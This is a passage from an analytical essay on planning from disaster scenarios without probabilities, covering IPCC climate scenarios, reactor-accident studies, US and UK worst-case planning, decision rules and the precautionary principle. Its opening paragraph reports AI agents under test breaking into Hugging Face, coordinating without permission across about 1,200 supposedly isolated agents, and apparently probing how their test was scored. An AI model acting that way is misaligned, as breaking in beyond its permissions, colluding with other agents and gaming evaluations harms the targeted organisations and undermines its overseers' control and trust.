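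They also assessed only systems available up to the middle of 2025, and in 2026 part of the scenario happened outside the laboratory. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models at three organisations during badly configured tests. In Betz's terms, it is no longer undecided whether AI agents can coordinate without permission and break into a real company's systems. It remains a supposition that such agents would seek lasting power,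 keep copies of themselves running beyond their developers' reach, and hold out against people trying to stop them.

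## What happened when institutions planned from scenarios without probabilities?

Climate scientists, nuclear regulators, American environmental agencies and British emergency planners have all had to decide whether to say how likely the disasters in their scenarios are. Only the climate scientists refused outright. The others recorded some judgement of likelihood, but at first they gave it little influence or applied it to only one scenario.

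### Forty climate scenarios

To calculate how warm the Earth will be in 2100, climate scientists need to know future emissions, which depend on population, wealth and fuels that nobody can foresee. In 2000 the IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* presented 40 scenarios built on four storylines. In A1, the world economy grows fast and regions become more alike. B1 has the same population as A1 but cleaner technology and an economy based on services. In A2, regions are self-reliant and the population keeps growing. In B2, people solve environmental problems locally. None of the scenarios included new policies to limit climate change.

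The writers assigned no probabilities to the scenarios. *Box SPM-1*, a summary in the same IPCC report, called all 40 scenarios "equally valid", and the IPCC warned readers against constructing a best estimate from them. But the writers had left out outlying "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios, so they had already made a judgement much like the energy ministry's about the rats.

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in 2001 to climate scenarios without odds, and restated his case in *Climate Change* (Schneider 2006). He thought politicians needed the odds to weigh global warming against housing, security and clean water. A collision with an asteroid ten kilometres wide would be an unimaginable catastrophe, but preventing one is nobody's chief concern because the chance is about 1 in 100 million a year. If experts refused to give odds for the climate scenarios, politicians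 would have to guess what the experts thought.

Schneider found it ridiculous to treat the egalitarian B1 as no less likely than A1FI, the fossil-fuel version of A1. He used to ask his audiences which was more probable, and of the thousands of people who raised their hands, he counted no more than half a dozen for B1. These votes are poor evidence of which scenario is more likely, but they suggest that readers form opinions about likelihood whether or not the writers supply any.

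Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied to Schneider in 2001 that social systems are fundamentally different from the systems natural scientists study. Nobody can rerun the twenty-first century and count the outcomes, as a physicist can with an experiment. They also thought that experts who assigned probabilities in ignorance would hide the uncertainty behind a spurious consensus. Schneider answered that natural scientists too must often estimate probabilities for things they can't measure, as van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues recount in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (2008).

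Emissions are also hard to forecast because people react to forecasts. If governments believed that very high emissions were 80% likely, they might pass laws to prevent them, and the forecast would then be wrong. In *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, Dessai and Hulme (2004) considered this problem largely intractable. They concluded that it was not yet clear whether probabilities help people adapt to climate change.

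Some users of the scenarios assigned probabilities themselves. In 2001 Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper wanted to estimate how probable various amounts of warming were, so they treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely. The result of equal weighting depends on what one counts. The 40 scenarios fell into six groups, three of which belonged to the A1 storyline. A1 therefore has a probability of one half if the six groups are weighted equally, but a quarter if the four storylines are. Because the IPCC hadn't assigned probabilities, the choice was left to people who knew less about the scenarios than the people who wrote them, as Schneider had predicted.

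Official probabilities might not have worked much better. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues warned in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004) that politicians would believe a set of probabilities when it suited their own values and priorities. They wanted analysts to start from the available policies and look for the futures in which each would do badly.

Van Vuuren and colleagues tried a compromise. The probability of fast economic growth is hard to estimate, but easier if one first supposes that globalisation continues. They therefore set ranges for growth, population, oil supplies and other inputs separately for each storyline, and ran an energy model 750 times with values drawn from those ranges. Projected emissions over the century ranged from 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon. The results for each storyline are conditional credences, with the same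 limitation as the official's 40% for a blackout given a storm.

### The dispute over RCP8.5

For the IPCC's next assessments, researchers replaced the 40 scenarios with four pathways, again without probabilities. The highest was RCP8.5, named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it would produce by 2100. It supposed a large population, slow technical progress and heavy coal use. Researchers liked using it because such strong warming stands out from natural climate variation. Many also described it as "business as usual", which sounds like a forecast of what will happen if governments do nothing new.

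In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that it was misleading to call the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 "business as usual". The scenario would require people to burn about five times as much coal by the end of the century, whereas existing policies were projected to lead to roughly 3°C of warming. They asked researchers to label RCP8.5 an unlikely worst case and to study more plausible pathways too.

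Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied that summer that the world had been following RCP8.5. Total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the pathway, and they thought RCP8.5 was also the best match up to 2050 under current and announced policies. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on high figures for land-use emissions, and that fossil-fuel emissions were falling below the pathway.

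The match up to 2020 is weak evidence about 2100, because the four pathways had hardly separated by 2020. Schwalm and colleagues calculated that the next closest pathway was RCP2.6, the lowest of the four, which was only about 7% off. Their claim about 2050 matters more, at least to an engineer designing something to last thirty years.

The two sides also used different words, with Hausfather and Peters calling RCP8.5 unlikely and Schwalm and colleagues calling it plausible. An event with a 3% chance is unlikely, but many people would also call it plausible. EDHEC's *Why we need climate scenario probabilities and how to get them* argues that nobody can tell who is right without probabilities. But it overstates Hausfather and Peters's position by reporting that they thought the scenario should never be considered.

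*High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* later compared the pathways with a large set of probabilistic projections. It found that the chance of emissions in 2100 exceeding those of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, was substantially below 1%. The projections rely partly on experts' judgements, so Grübler and Nakicenovic's old complaint applies to them, but even if the chance were five times higher, SSP5-8.5 would not be business as usual.

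A low chance of extreme emissions doesn't mean an equally low chance of extreme warming, since the climate may be more sensitive to carbon dioxide than scientists expect. In 2022 *Climate Endgame*, by Luke Kemp and colleagues, called for much more research on warming of 3°C and above, and on whether it could lead to famine, war or the collapse of societies. It also called for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change. It argued partly that researchers had studied high warming less than its probability warranted. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie objected that studies of catastrophe often rely on implausible emissions. That is a good reason to use more plausible emissions in those studies, but not to stop studying how 4°C of warming would affect harvests.

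### What the new climate scenarios decided

Climate modellers run their models on shared scenarios in rounds, and the results of the seventh round, CMIP7, will feed into the next IPCC report. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, April 2026) presented the new scenarios. Van Vuuren, the first author, had worked on conditional probabilities in 2008.

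Van Vuuren and colleagues judge that SSP5-8.5 has become implausible. They cite the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policies, recent emissions and the 2020 article by Hausfather and Peters. Their own top scenario, called High, is meant to be "as high as plausible". In it, governments abandon climate policies, countries turn inward, and the rapid fall in the cost of renewables ends. Under the scenarios with the most emissions, the world would emit about a third more in 2100 than it does today and warm by almost 3.5°C. The warming figure is a central estimate, and IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7* points out that warming could still exceed 4°C.

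"Plausible" here means having a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring". In 2000 the IPCC refused to rank its scenarios, but its successors use likelihood to decide where the range of scenarios ends, and they expect the High scenario to be less likely than those in the middle. They still give no probabilities, because calculating them requires judgements that climate researchers don't widely share.

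They acknowledge that plausibility is a subjective judgement too, and that theirs depends on supposing that climate change does no harm to farming or economic growth. Every scenario assumes this so that other researchers who use the results don't count the damage twice. The assumption is hardest to believe in High, where the harm would be greatest. A world that warmed by 3.5°C might be too poor to keep emitting as much as High requires.

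In *The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On*, a critic writing for the American Enterprise Institute complains that the highest plausible scenario, High, has no formal assessment of plausibility behind it. The complaint is fair, since a reader can't tell whether "non-negligible" means a probability of 5% or 0.1%. But van Vuuren and colleagues do give reasons that others can dispute. For example, High assumes that people burn far more fossil fuel than companies could extract at today's prices, though less than the estimated total in the ground.

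*On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, reports that in May 2026 the American president announced that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. RCP8.5 was a supposition, not a forecast, but scientists who had spent years calling it "business as usual" had made it easy to mistake for one.

### A reactor accident near a city

In 1957 the United States Congress wanted to know how much damage an accident at a nuclear power station could do, because companies wouldn't build one without insurance. The Atomic Energy Commission published a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory, known as WASH-740. WASH-740 described a hypothetical reactor thirty miles from a city of about a million people. In the worst case, half of the radioactive material produced in the fuel escaped, and the weather carried it towards the city. The study estimated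 up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

WASH-740, the 1957 study of reactor accidents, did include experts' estimates of how likely a major accident was. Some experts declined to give a number because they thought it would be meaningless. The others' guesses ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion a year for each reactor, a factor of 10,000. The study's damage figures didn't depend on these guesses, so Congress could use the figures without deciding which experts were right. Private insurers were offering about $60 million of cover, so in anything like the worst case, most victims would get nothing. That September Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government money and capped the industry's liability at the combined total.

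The figures were harder to use for deciding whether reactors were safe enough. When Brookhaven repeated the study in the mid-1960s for larger reactors, it found that an accident might kill 45,000 people and contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. The Commission withheld the results until 1973, partly because officials feared that the public would notice the deaths and overlook how unlikely they were. Meanwhile, engineers designed reactors to withstand the "maximum credible accident" and made little provision for anything worse. In 1967 Frank Farmer, a British safety expert, objected that no sharp line separates credible accidents from incredible ones. He proposed allowing reactors a small chance of a small release of radioactivity and a much smaller chance of a large one.

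The Commission's next big study followed Farmer's approach. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led it, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in 1975 as WASH-1400. His team started from an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. If, to use invented numbers, a pipe broke once in 1,000 years and the emergency pumps then failed one time in 100, a break without cooling would happen once in 100,000 years. To find the chance that the pumps would fail, the team worked backwards from that failure to the valves, motors and people that could cause it.

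The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. It also found that small leaks and operator mistakes contributed more to the danger than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. WASH-740 could not have shown this, because it began with the radioactivity already escaping.

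The summary of WASH-1400 made bolder claims, the best known being that a hundred reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a falling meteorite was. Critics attacked both the comparison and the numbers. A panel of the American Physical Society found that the 1974 draft had seriously underestimated deaths from cancer years after an accident. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but was sure that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

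Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had warned about this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error. Lewis's group had also praised the team's method, and regulators went on to use it more. In 1995 the Commission adopted a policy of using it in all regulatory matters as far as the data and methods allowed.

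The estimate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years was probably too low for the world as a whole. Five cores have melted in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 4,000, counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima. The comparison is rough because Rasmussen's team studied two American plants. The scenario in WASH-740 couldn't be checked against the record even roughly, because it came with no probability.

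### The worst case in American law

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before approving it. Sometimes an agency doesn't know the effects and can't find them out at a reasonable cost. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, which oversaw the Act from the White House, told agencies that they could go ahead in that situation only if they analysed the worst case and indicated how probable it was.

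This rule required agencies to give a likelihood but set no level below which they could stop analysing a catastrophe. The Army Corps of Engineers had not analysed what would happen if a supertanker lost its whole cargo in the bay at Galveston, Texas, where an oil port was planned. In 1983 a federal appeals court ruled that it had to, however remote the chance. Other courts required agencies to analyse the possibility that the weedkiller they wanted to spray on forests caused cancer, though the agencies thought it safe.

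Agencies complained that an opponent could always think of a worse case than the one they had analysed. The Council eventually agreed, saying that worst-case analysis led to "endless hypothesis and speculation", and replaced the rule in 1986. Agencies now had to say what information was missing, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the "reasonably foreseeable" effects. These included catastrophes with a low probability, provided that credible evidence supported the analysis and it wasn't pure conjecture. Critics replied that a worst case is most useful when there is little evidence, and that the new rule would give agencies less reason to investigate dangers they knew nothing about.

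The Supreme Court settled the matter in 1989 in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*. The Forest Service wanted to allow a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State, and an appeals court had told it to analyse the worst that could happen to local mule deer. The justices unanimously disagreed, holding that the National Environmental Policy Act itself had never required a worst-case analysis and that the Council on Environmental Quality had been entitled to change its rule. In the Court's view, the Act allows an agency to make an unwise decision as long as it is an informed one.

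The 1986 rule is now gone too. In 2023 Congress wrote the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" into the Act. The Council removed all of its regulations under the Act in April 2025 and made the removal final in January 2026, so each agency now follows its own procedures. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how far a study should go. Agencies may still analyse a worst case, but no general federal rule requires it.

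### Britain's reasonable worst case

The British government has published a National Risk Register since 2008. For each risk, officials suppose a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of the event, and then estimate its likelihood. The 2023 edition uses five likelihood bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%. Officials therefore judge likelihood twice, first when they discard versions that are too improbable and again when they score the one they keep.

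The 2017 edition contained two scenarios for a new disease. In one, up to half the population fell ill with pandemic influenza and between 20,000 and 750,000 people died. In the other, an emerging infection other than influenza affected several thousand people and killed up to 100. Covid-19 was an emerging infection, as in the second scenario, but it killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, so its consequences were closer to those in the first.

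The UK's Covid-19 inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, reported in July 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The national strategy dated from 2011 and was about influenza, which planners assumed nobody could stop from spreading. They prepared to treat the sick and handle the dead, and gave little thought to mass testing, contact tracing or closing schools. In 2016, officials rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in an exercise called Alice and discussed quarantine, but this did not change the strategy.

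Influenza had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so it was sensible to expect another. But two other coronaviruses had caused deadly outbreaks since 2002, so the inquiry's criticism didn't rely only on hindsight. Officials could have thought influenza the most likely cause and still asked what they would do about something else. Even with likelihood scores in front of them, they made the mistake Betz described and planned only for the most likely case.

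The inquiry told the government to stop relying on single scenarios and consider a range of them for each kind of risk. It also asked for more attention to preventing disasters and to how several might combine. The 2023 register had already replaced pandemic influenza with a respiratory pandemic caused by an unspecified virus. The government accepted the need for a wider range of scenarios in January 2025, but the register it published that month is still based on reasonable worst cases.

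A House of Lords committee had asked for similar changes in 2021, before the inquiry reported. It criticised the register for concentrating on separate events and wanted more attention to the country's vulnerability to all of them. That approach favours plans that work whatever the cause, like the energy ministry's plans for a blackout. It would have helped less with Covid-19, because a plan for a virus nobody can contain may be wrong for a containable one.

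### How far the four cases agree

In all four cases, planners could work out what would follow from a disaster without agreeing on how likely it was. Sometimes that was enough, as when Congress learned from WASH-740 that private insurance was too small. Problems arose when people used a scenario to set priorities or to decide what was safe enough. They then either supplied a likelihood of their own, as Wigley and Raper did with equal weights, or had no reason to stop at one disaster rather than imagine a worse one.

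But not all the institutions responded by adopting probabilities. Nuclear regulators did, while the Council on Environmental Quality asked for credible evidence, the climate modellers made a distinction in words, and the British inquiry asked for more scenarios. Probabilities also caused problems. WASH-1400 stated its probabilities with too much confidence, and the British scores didn't show officials that the plan covered only one kind of pandemic.

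Four cases are too few to show that leaving out probabilities leads to bad plans, and they aren't a fair sample. They are well documented because people fought over them in journals, courts and public inquiries. An agency that wrote good plans from scenarios without probabilities would have left far fewer records. The institutions also faced other pressures. American agencies, for instance, wanted fewer lawsuits and might have wanted the 1978 rule gone even if it had produced excellent analysis. Nobody knows what would have happened if the IPCC had given probabilities in 2000. Researchers might never have called an extreme pathway business as usual, or they might have argued about the probabilities for the next twenty years.

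## Can a choice between precautions be made without probabilities?

Once a ministry has supposed a disaster, it has to decide what to buy, build or ban. It can make a few of these decisions without judging how likely anything is. Most need some judgement of likelihood, though often a much rougher one than people expect.

### Precautions that are best whatever happens

Suppose a hospital can install its new generator in the basement or on the second floor for the same price. The generator would survive a flood only on the second floor. In a solar storm, a cyberattack or an uneventful year, the two positions are equally good. The manager should choose the second floor even if she doesn't know how likely a flood is. Decision theorists say that the second floor *dominates* the basement, because it is better in at least one scenario and worse in none.

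Her argument is a proof by cases, so her list of cases must leave nothing out. If an earthquake could bring the generator down through the ceiling, the second floor no longer dominates. Her choice also must not affect which case occurs. Fatalists overlook this when they argue:

1. Either patients will die in the next blackout or they won't.
2. If they will, precautions are useless.
3. If they won't, precautions are unnecessary.
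4. Therefore precautions are a waste of money.

The philosopher Michael Dummett discussed a version of this argument in which people in wartime London saw no point in sheltering from air raids. Line 2 is wrong because the patients may die only for lack of precautions. The manager can safely divide the future into "storm" and "no storm" instead, since nothing she does affects the sun.

Few precautions dominate doing nothing, because most cost money that is wasted if the disaster never comes. A second benefit can make up for that cost. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes Chisholm and Clarke's (1993) argument for "dual purpose" policies, such as measures against climate change that also solve a local environmental problem. If cleaner air alone justifies closing a coal plant, a city can close it without estimating how fast the climate will warm.

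### Planning for the worst case

Maximin is a rule for choosing when no option dominates. We compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a month-long blackout would cost the country $1,000 billion, and the energy ministry could halve that loss by spending $20 billion on fuel stores, hand pumps and spare transformers. These figures are invented. The total costs, in billions of dollars, are:

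| Option | Month-long blackout | No blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the programme | 520 | 20 |
| Don't buy it | 1,000 | 0 |

Under maximin, the ministry buys the programme, because a worst-case cost of $520 billion is better than one of $1,000 billion. But it would also pay up to $500 billion for the programme even if the chance of a blackout were one in a billion, which is as much as it would pay if a blackout were certain.

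Minimax regret is a less extreme rule, which chooses the option with the smaller maximum regret. If the ministry buys the programme and there is no blackout, it will regret spending $20 billion. If it doesn't buy and there is a blackout, it will regret losing $480 billion that it could have saved. So it buys under this rule too. It would pay up to $250 billion, as it would if it thought a blackout exactly as likely as not. Neither rule uses a probability, but someone who weighed costs against benefits would need a high probability of a blackout to justify spending so much.

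The two rules sometimes disagree. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake is dying and nobody fully understands why. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to animals as a loss of 5, the total losses under three scientific opinions are:

| Option | Only iron will save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
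|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| Do nothing | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Under maximin we do nothing, because the largest possible loss is 12 if we do nothing and 17 if we add iron. Under minimax regret we add iron, because the largest possible regret is 5 if we add it and 7 if we don't. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he prefers maximin. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits we would miss. Anyone willing to average the losses could decide using a probability, since adding iron is better if the first opinion has more than a 5 in 12 chance of being right.

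Both rules also depend on which scenarios are in the table. Suppose a ministry employee adds a scenario in which the new equipment has a hidden fault and causes a two-month blackout that costs $2,000 billion. Buying the programme would then have the worse worst case, so under maximin the ministry should refuse it. Neither rule helps decide whether that scenario belongs in the table.

### Plans that work in many futures

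Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed robust decision making at RAND so that planners would depend less on any one scenario. Analysts use a computer to test a plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for features shared by the futures in which it fails, change the plan so that it fails in fewer of them, and test it again. The aim is a plan that does acceptably across a wide range of futures, even if other plans would do better in some of them.

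Lempert and David Groves used this method with a water agency in southern California. They found that the agency's plan could do badly if rainfall declined sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked through to the groundwater. The agency could avoid many of these failures by monitoring its supplies and investing more if shortages seemed likely.

Analysts can find such weaknesses without probabilities, but someone still has to choose which futures to test. Calling a plan for the power grid 90% safe because it works in 900 out of 1,000 futures treats every future as equally likely, as Wigley and Raper treated the climate scenarios. If the analysts had included 400 futures with severe storms instead of 100, the same plan might have failed in 400.

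Lempert can reply that he uses the futures to find the conditions under which a plan fails, not to count how often it fails. This is a good reply, but if the grid fails only when a severe storm coincides with a fuel shortage, the ministry must still decide whether that combination is likely enough to justify a more expensive plan. Analysts can make the decision easier by working out how likely the combination would have to be.

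### The break-even probability

The break-even probability is the probability of a disaster above which a precaution is worth its cost. The ministry's programme saves $500 billion if there is a blackout and nothing if there isn't. If p is the probability of a blackout and C is the cost of the programme in billions of dollars, the programme is worth buying when its average saving exceeds its cost:

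500 × p > C, or p > C/500

The official has already calculated that, without a probability for the storm, she can only put the probability of a blackout between about 1.1% and 40%. Suppose her invented figures apply to a month-long blackout during the ten years the programme would last. What she should do then depends on the price:

| Cost of the programme | Break-even probability of a blackout | Decision |
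|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 0.4% | Buy it, however likely the storm is |
| $20 billion | 4% | Buy it if the storm's probability is above about 7.4% |
| $250 billion | 50% | Don't buy it, however likely the storm is |

At $2 billion, the break-even probability is below her whole range, so she needs no probability for the storm. At $250 billion it is above the whole range, so she doesn't need one either. At $20 billion it falls inside the range. If s is the probability of the storm, she should buy the programme when:

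0.4 × s + 0.0111 × (1 − s) > 0.04

This is true when s is above about 7.4%. She still doesn't need an exact figure. Two colleagues who put the storm's probability at 10% and 20% can agree to buy the programme, but someone who can say only that it is between 1% and 20% can't decide yet. The storm's probability matters only if the programme costs between about $5.6 billion and $200 billion.

These results all depend on conditional probabilities, which may be wrong. If the chance of a blackout without a storm were 0.1% instead of 1.1%, even the $2 billion programme would be worth buying only if the storm's probability were above about 0.75%. If a storm had a 20% instead of a 40% chance of causing a blackout, the threshold for the $20 billion programme would rise from 7.4% to about 15%.

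The $2 billion programme must also be useful no matter what causes the blackout. Devices that protect the grid only against solar storms would save nothing in a blackout caused by a cyberattack. Even if they also cost $2 billion, the ministry would have to think the storm more than 1% likely to justify buying them instead. Fuel stores and hand pumps are easier to justify without a probability for the storm because they are useful in any blackout.

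The calculation also counts a saving of $500 billion as 500 times as good as a saving of $1 billion. Someone who thinks a month without power would be worse than its cost in money can enter a larger loss, which lowers the break-even probability. If she enters an infinite loss, as some people might for human extinction, the break-even probability falls to zero, and any precaution that reduced the risk at all would be worth any price.

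### The precautionary principle

Governments often justify precautions by appealing to the precautionary principle instead of weighing costs. The best-known statement of the principle is in the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Supporters point to cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of harm until it was too late to prevent much of it.

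The Rio Declaration doesn't specify how good the evidence of a threat must be. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more exact version in 2006. He recommends maximin, but only under four conditions that he adapted from John Rawls:

- Nobody can estimate the likelihood of the outcomes, or any estimate would be very insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
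- The options that maximin rules out could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic.

The second condition prevents Gardiner's version from justifying precautions at any price. A ministry that might care little about saving $2 billion would care a great deal about saving $400 billion, which could pay for many hospitals. The fourth condition excludes far-fetched threats, though it requires the kind of judgement that made "plausible" hard to define.

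Gardiner thinks his version fits clear cases of sensible precaution, such as buying insurance, and that many people who argue about precautions against climate change are really arguing about whether the four conditions hold. A reply to Gardiner, *There is no core to precaution*, disputes that one rule can capture precaution. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation and argues that nobody can rank them from weak to strong.

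The philosopher Daniel Steel also doubts that one fixed rule will fit every case, so in 2014 he offered a template, under which a certain precaution should be taken if a threat is harmful enough and the evidence for it meets a certain standard. The user fills in the harm, the standard and the precaution, subject to two requirements that Steel calls consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the completed rule must not also recommend against the precaution. Efficiency means that if several precautions pass this test, the user must choose the cheapest. To set the standard of evidence, the user decides which harm to avoid, then adopts the least demanding standard that gives consistent advice.

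### Manson's opposite catastrophe

Steel's consistency requirement addresses an objection that the philosopher Neil Manson made in 2002. Manson attacked a strong form of the principle, which requires people to prevent any activity that might cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. His objection works as a reductio. A common example is about climate change:

1. Suppose that we must prevent any activity that might cause a catastrophe.
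2. Burning fossil fuels might cause warming that ends humanity, so we must stop.
3. Stopping might cause an economic collapse, then a nuclear war that ends humanity, so we must not stop.
4. We can't both stop and not stop. Therefore the principle in line 1 is false.

The objection resembles a familiar reply to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the reward might be infinite. But there might be a god who punishes people for believing without evidence, so the same reasoning would also support not believing. Similarly, an inventive critic can describe a way for any proposed precaution to end in disaster. *Precautions & nature* likewise argues that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle are incoherent.

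Gardiner can reply that the story in line 3 isn't realistic enough to count. Steel can raise the standard of evidence until the conflict disappears. Suppose the ministry wants to avoid a month-long blackout and takes seriously any threat that nobody has ruled out. It must then install devices to protect the grid from storms. But nobody has ruled out a hidden fault in the devices that would cause a month-long blackout, so it also must not install them. If the ministry instead requires a known mechanism that has already caused a large blackout, the storm qualifies because one caused a large blackout in Quebec. An imagined fault in a new device doesn't qualify, so the advice is consistent.

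David Resnik's version of the principle is more vulnerable to Manson's objection. Resnik recommends reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious, but he says a threat can be plausible even if we think it almost impossible. If such threats count as plausible, many of Manson's opposite catastrophes may count too.

Steel's reply answers the objection when the evidence for the original threat is clearly better, but sometimes it isn't. A government that approves a vaccine early may prevent thousands of deaths from an epidemic, or may cause thousands through a rare side effect. If early approvals have done both in the past, no standard of evidence will admit one threat and exclude the other. The government then has to compare how likely the two are, though it may not need numbers, since it might be obvious that the epidemic is the greater danger.

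Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the difficulty goes beyond far-fetched stories. He proves that it is hard to reconcile two plausible versions of the principle with accepting any trade-off at all between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods, yet most people accept some. For example, a ministry that moves an engineer from storm defences to repairing hospital heating slightly increases the risk of a catastrophe, but few people would forbid the move. Once we allow such trade-offs, we need to know how much extra risk is too much.

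### A small chance of enormous stakes

If the stakes are high enough, the break-even probability is close to zero. Longtermists believe that improving the distant future is among the most important things people can do, partly because so many people might live in it. The philosopher David Thorstad has pointed out that the value of preventing extinction now depends on how dangerous later centuries will be. If humanity has a 20% chance of going extinct in every century, it will survive four more centuries on average. Completely removing this century's risk would raise the average to five. An extra century would be very good, but it isn't the astronomical benefit that longtermists often claim.

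The gain is much larger if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century but one in a million in every later century. Removing this century's risk then adds 200,000 centuries on average. The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. Thorstad thinks there is little evidence for it.

Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that a critic must do more than show that such a hypothesis is probably false. With the figures above, a 1% chance that it is true would contribute 2,000 centuries to the average gain. The hypothesis would contribute less than one century only if its probability were below 1 in 200,000. So someone could be 99% sure that the hypothesis is false and still have to base her decision mainly on the chance that it is true.

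In December 2025 Thorstad complained that longtermists were assigning a "nontrivial" probability to their claims instead of giving evidence for them. Anyone can do the same for other claims, such as his invented "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. This would be very bad, but nobody should give it a 1% chance just because it can be described. He also noted that the time of perils hypothesis combines several strong claims: that the risk is very high now, that it will fall by a factor of ten thousand or more within a few centuries, and that it will stay low for perhaps a million years. Each small probability a defender relies on also weakens her argument. If it needs three separate assumptions and each has a 1% chance given the others, the expected stakes shrink by a factor of a million.

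Chappell replied that Thorstad had mistaken his explanation of how to average over possibilities for an argument for a particular probability. He also objected to putting the burden of proof on longtermists, because people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with and neither side can treat its own starting point as the default. He added that refusing to assign a probability to something amounts to giving it no weight.

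Chappell is right about what the critic has to show. But supposing something doesn't give it a probability, and at most 100 mutually exclusive futures can have a 1% chance each. Anyone can describe more than 100, so a defender of the time of perils needs some reason to put it among the likelier ones. One participant in the discussion argued that most people want humanity to survive, so they may work to reduce the risk and keep it low, whereas nobody is working towards endless carols. That makes the time of perils much more credible than the time of carols, but it doesn't show whether its probability is closer to 1% or to one in a million.

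Chappell's claim about refusing to assign a probability is too strong. A ministry that buys the $2 billion programme has not ignored the storm, even though it hasn't assigned it a probability. His point applies better to the $20 billion programme, because a ministry that refuses to judge whether the storm is more than 7.4% likely will probably do nothing.

### Writers and underwriters

When a decision does depend on a probability, the people who wrote the scenario may be the wrong people to estimate it, since imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose dividing the work for catastrophes involving advanced AI. One group would write detailed scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how often each kind of disaster would happen and how much it would cost. An agency would then combine the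 estimates, publish them and commission another scenario.

Carpenter and colleagues take their model from an American government programme for terrorism insurance. Its 2024 request to insurers described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, including the time, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers had to estimate what they would lose, but not how likely such a bomb was. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the detailed supposition and add a probability.

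Their mathematical model compares an analyst who uses this process with one who doesn't. Suppose the underwriters think a certain disaster would happen once in 200 years on average and cost $100 billion each time. It therefore adds $0.5 billion a year to the expected losses. An analyst who relies on past disasters might have a 30% chance of noticing this one anyway. On average, she leaves out 70% of the $0.5 billion, or $0.35 billion a year. For a whole list of disasters, her shortfall is the sum of:

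(1 − π) × λ × ξ

Here π is the chance that she notices a disaster without the process, λ is the average number of times a year the disaster happens, and ξ is the average loss each time. The model also shows that she underestimates how much losses could vary, and that the process helps most in its early rounds if she gradually gets better at noticing disasters on her own.

These results follow almost directly from the assumptions. The shortfall is measured against the underwriters' estimates, not the true risk. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated costs but assume that these average out to zero. The model therefore doesn't show that underwriters can tell a disaster that happens once in 200 years from one that happens once in 20,000. If the true figure were once in 20,000 years, the disaster would add only $0.005 billion a year, and the analyst who usually overlooked it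 would be closer to the truth than the underwriters.

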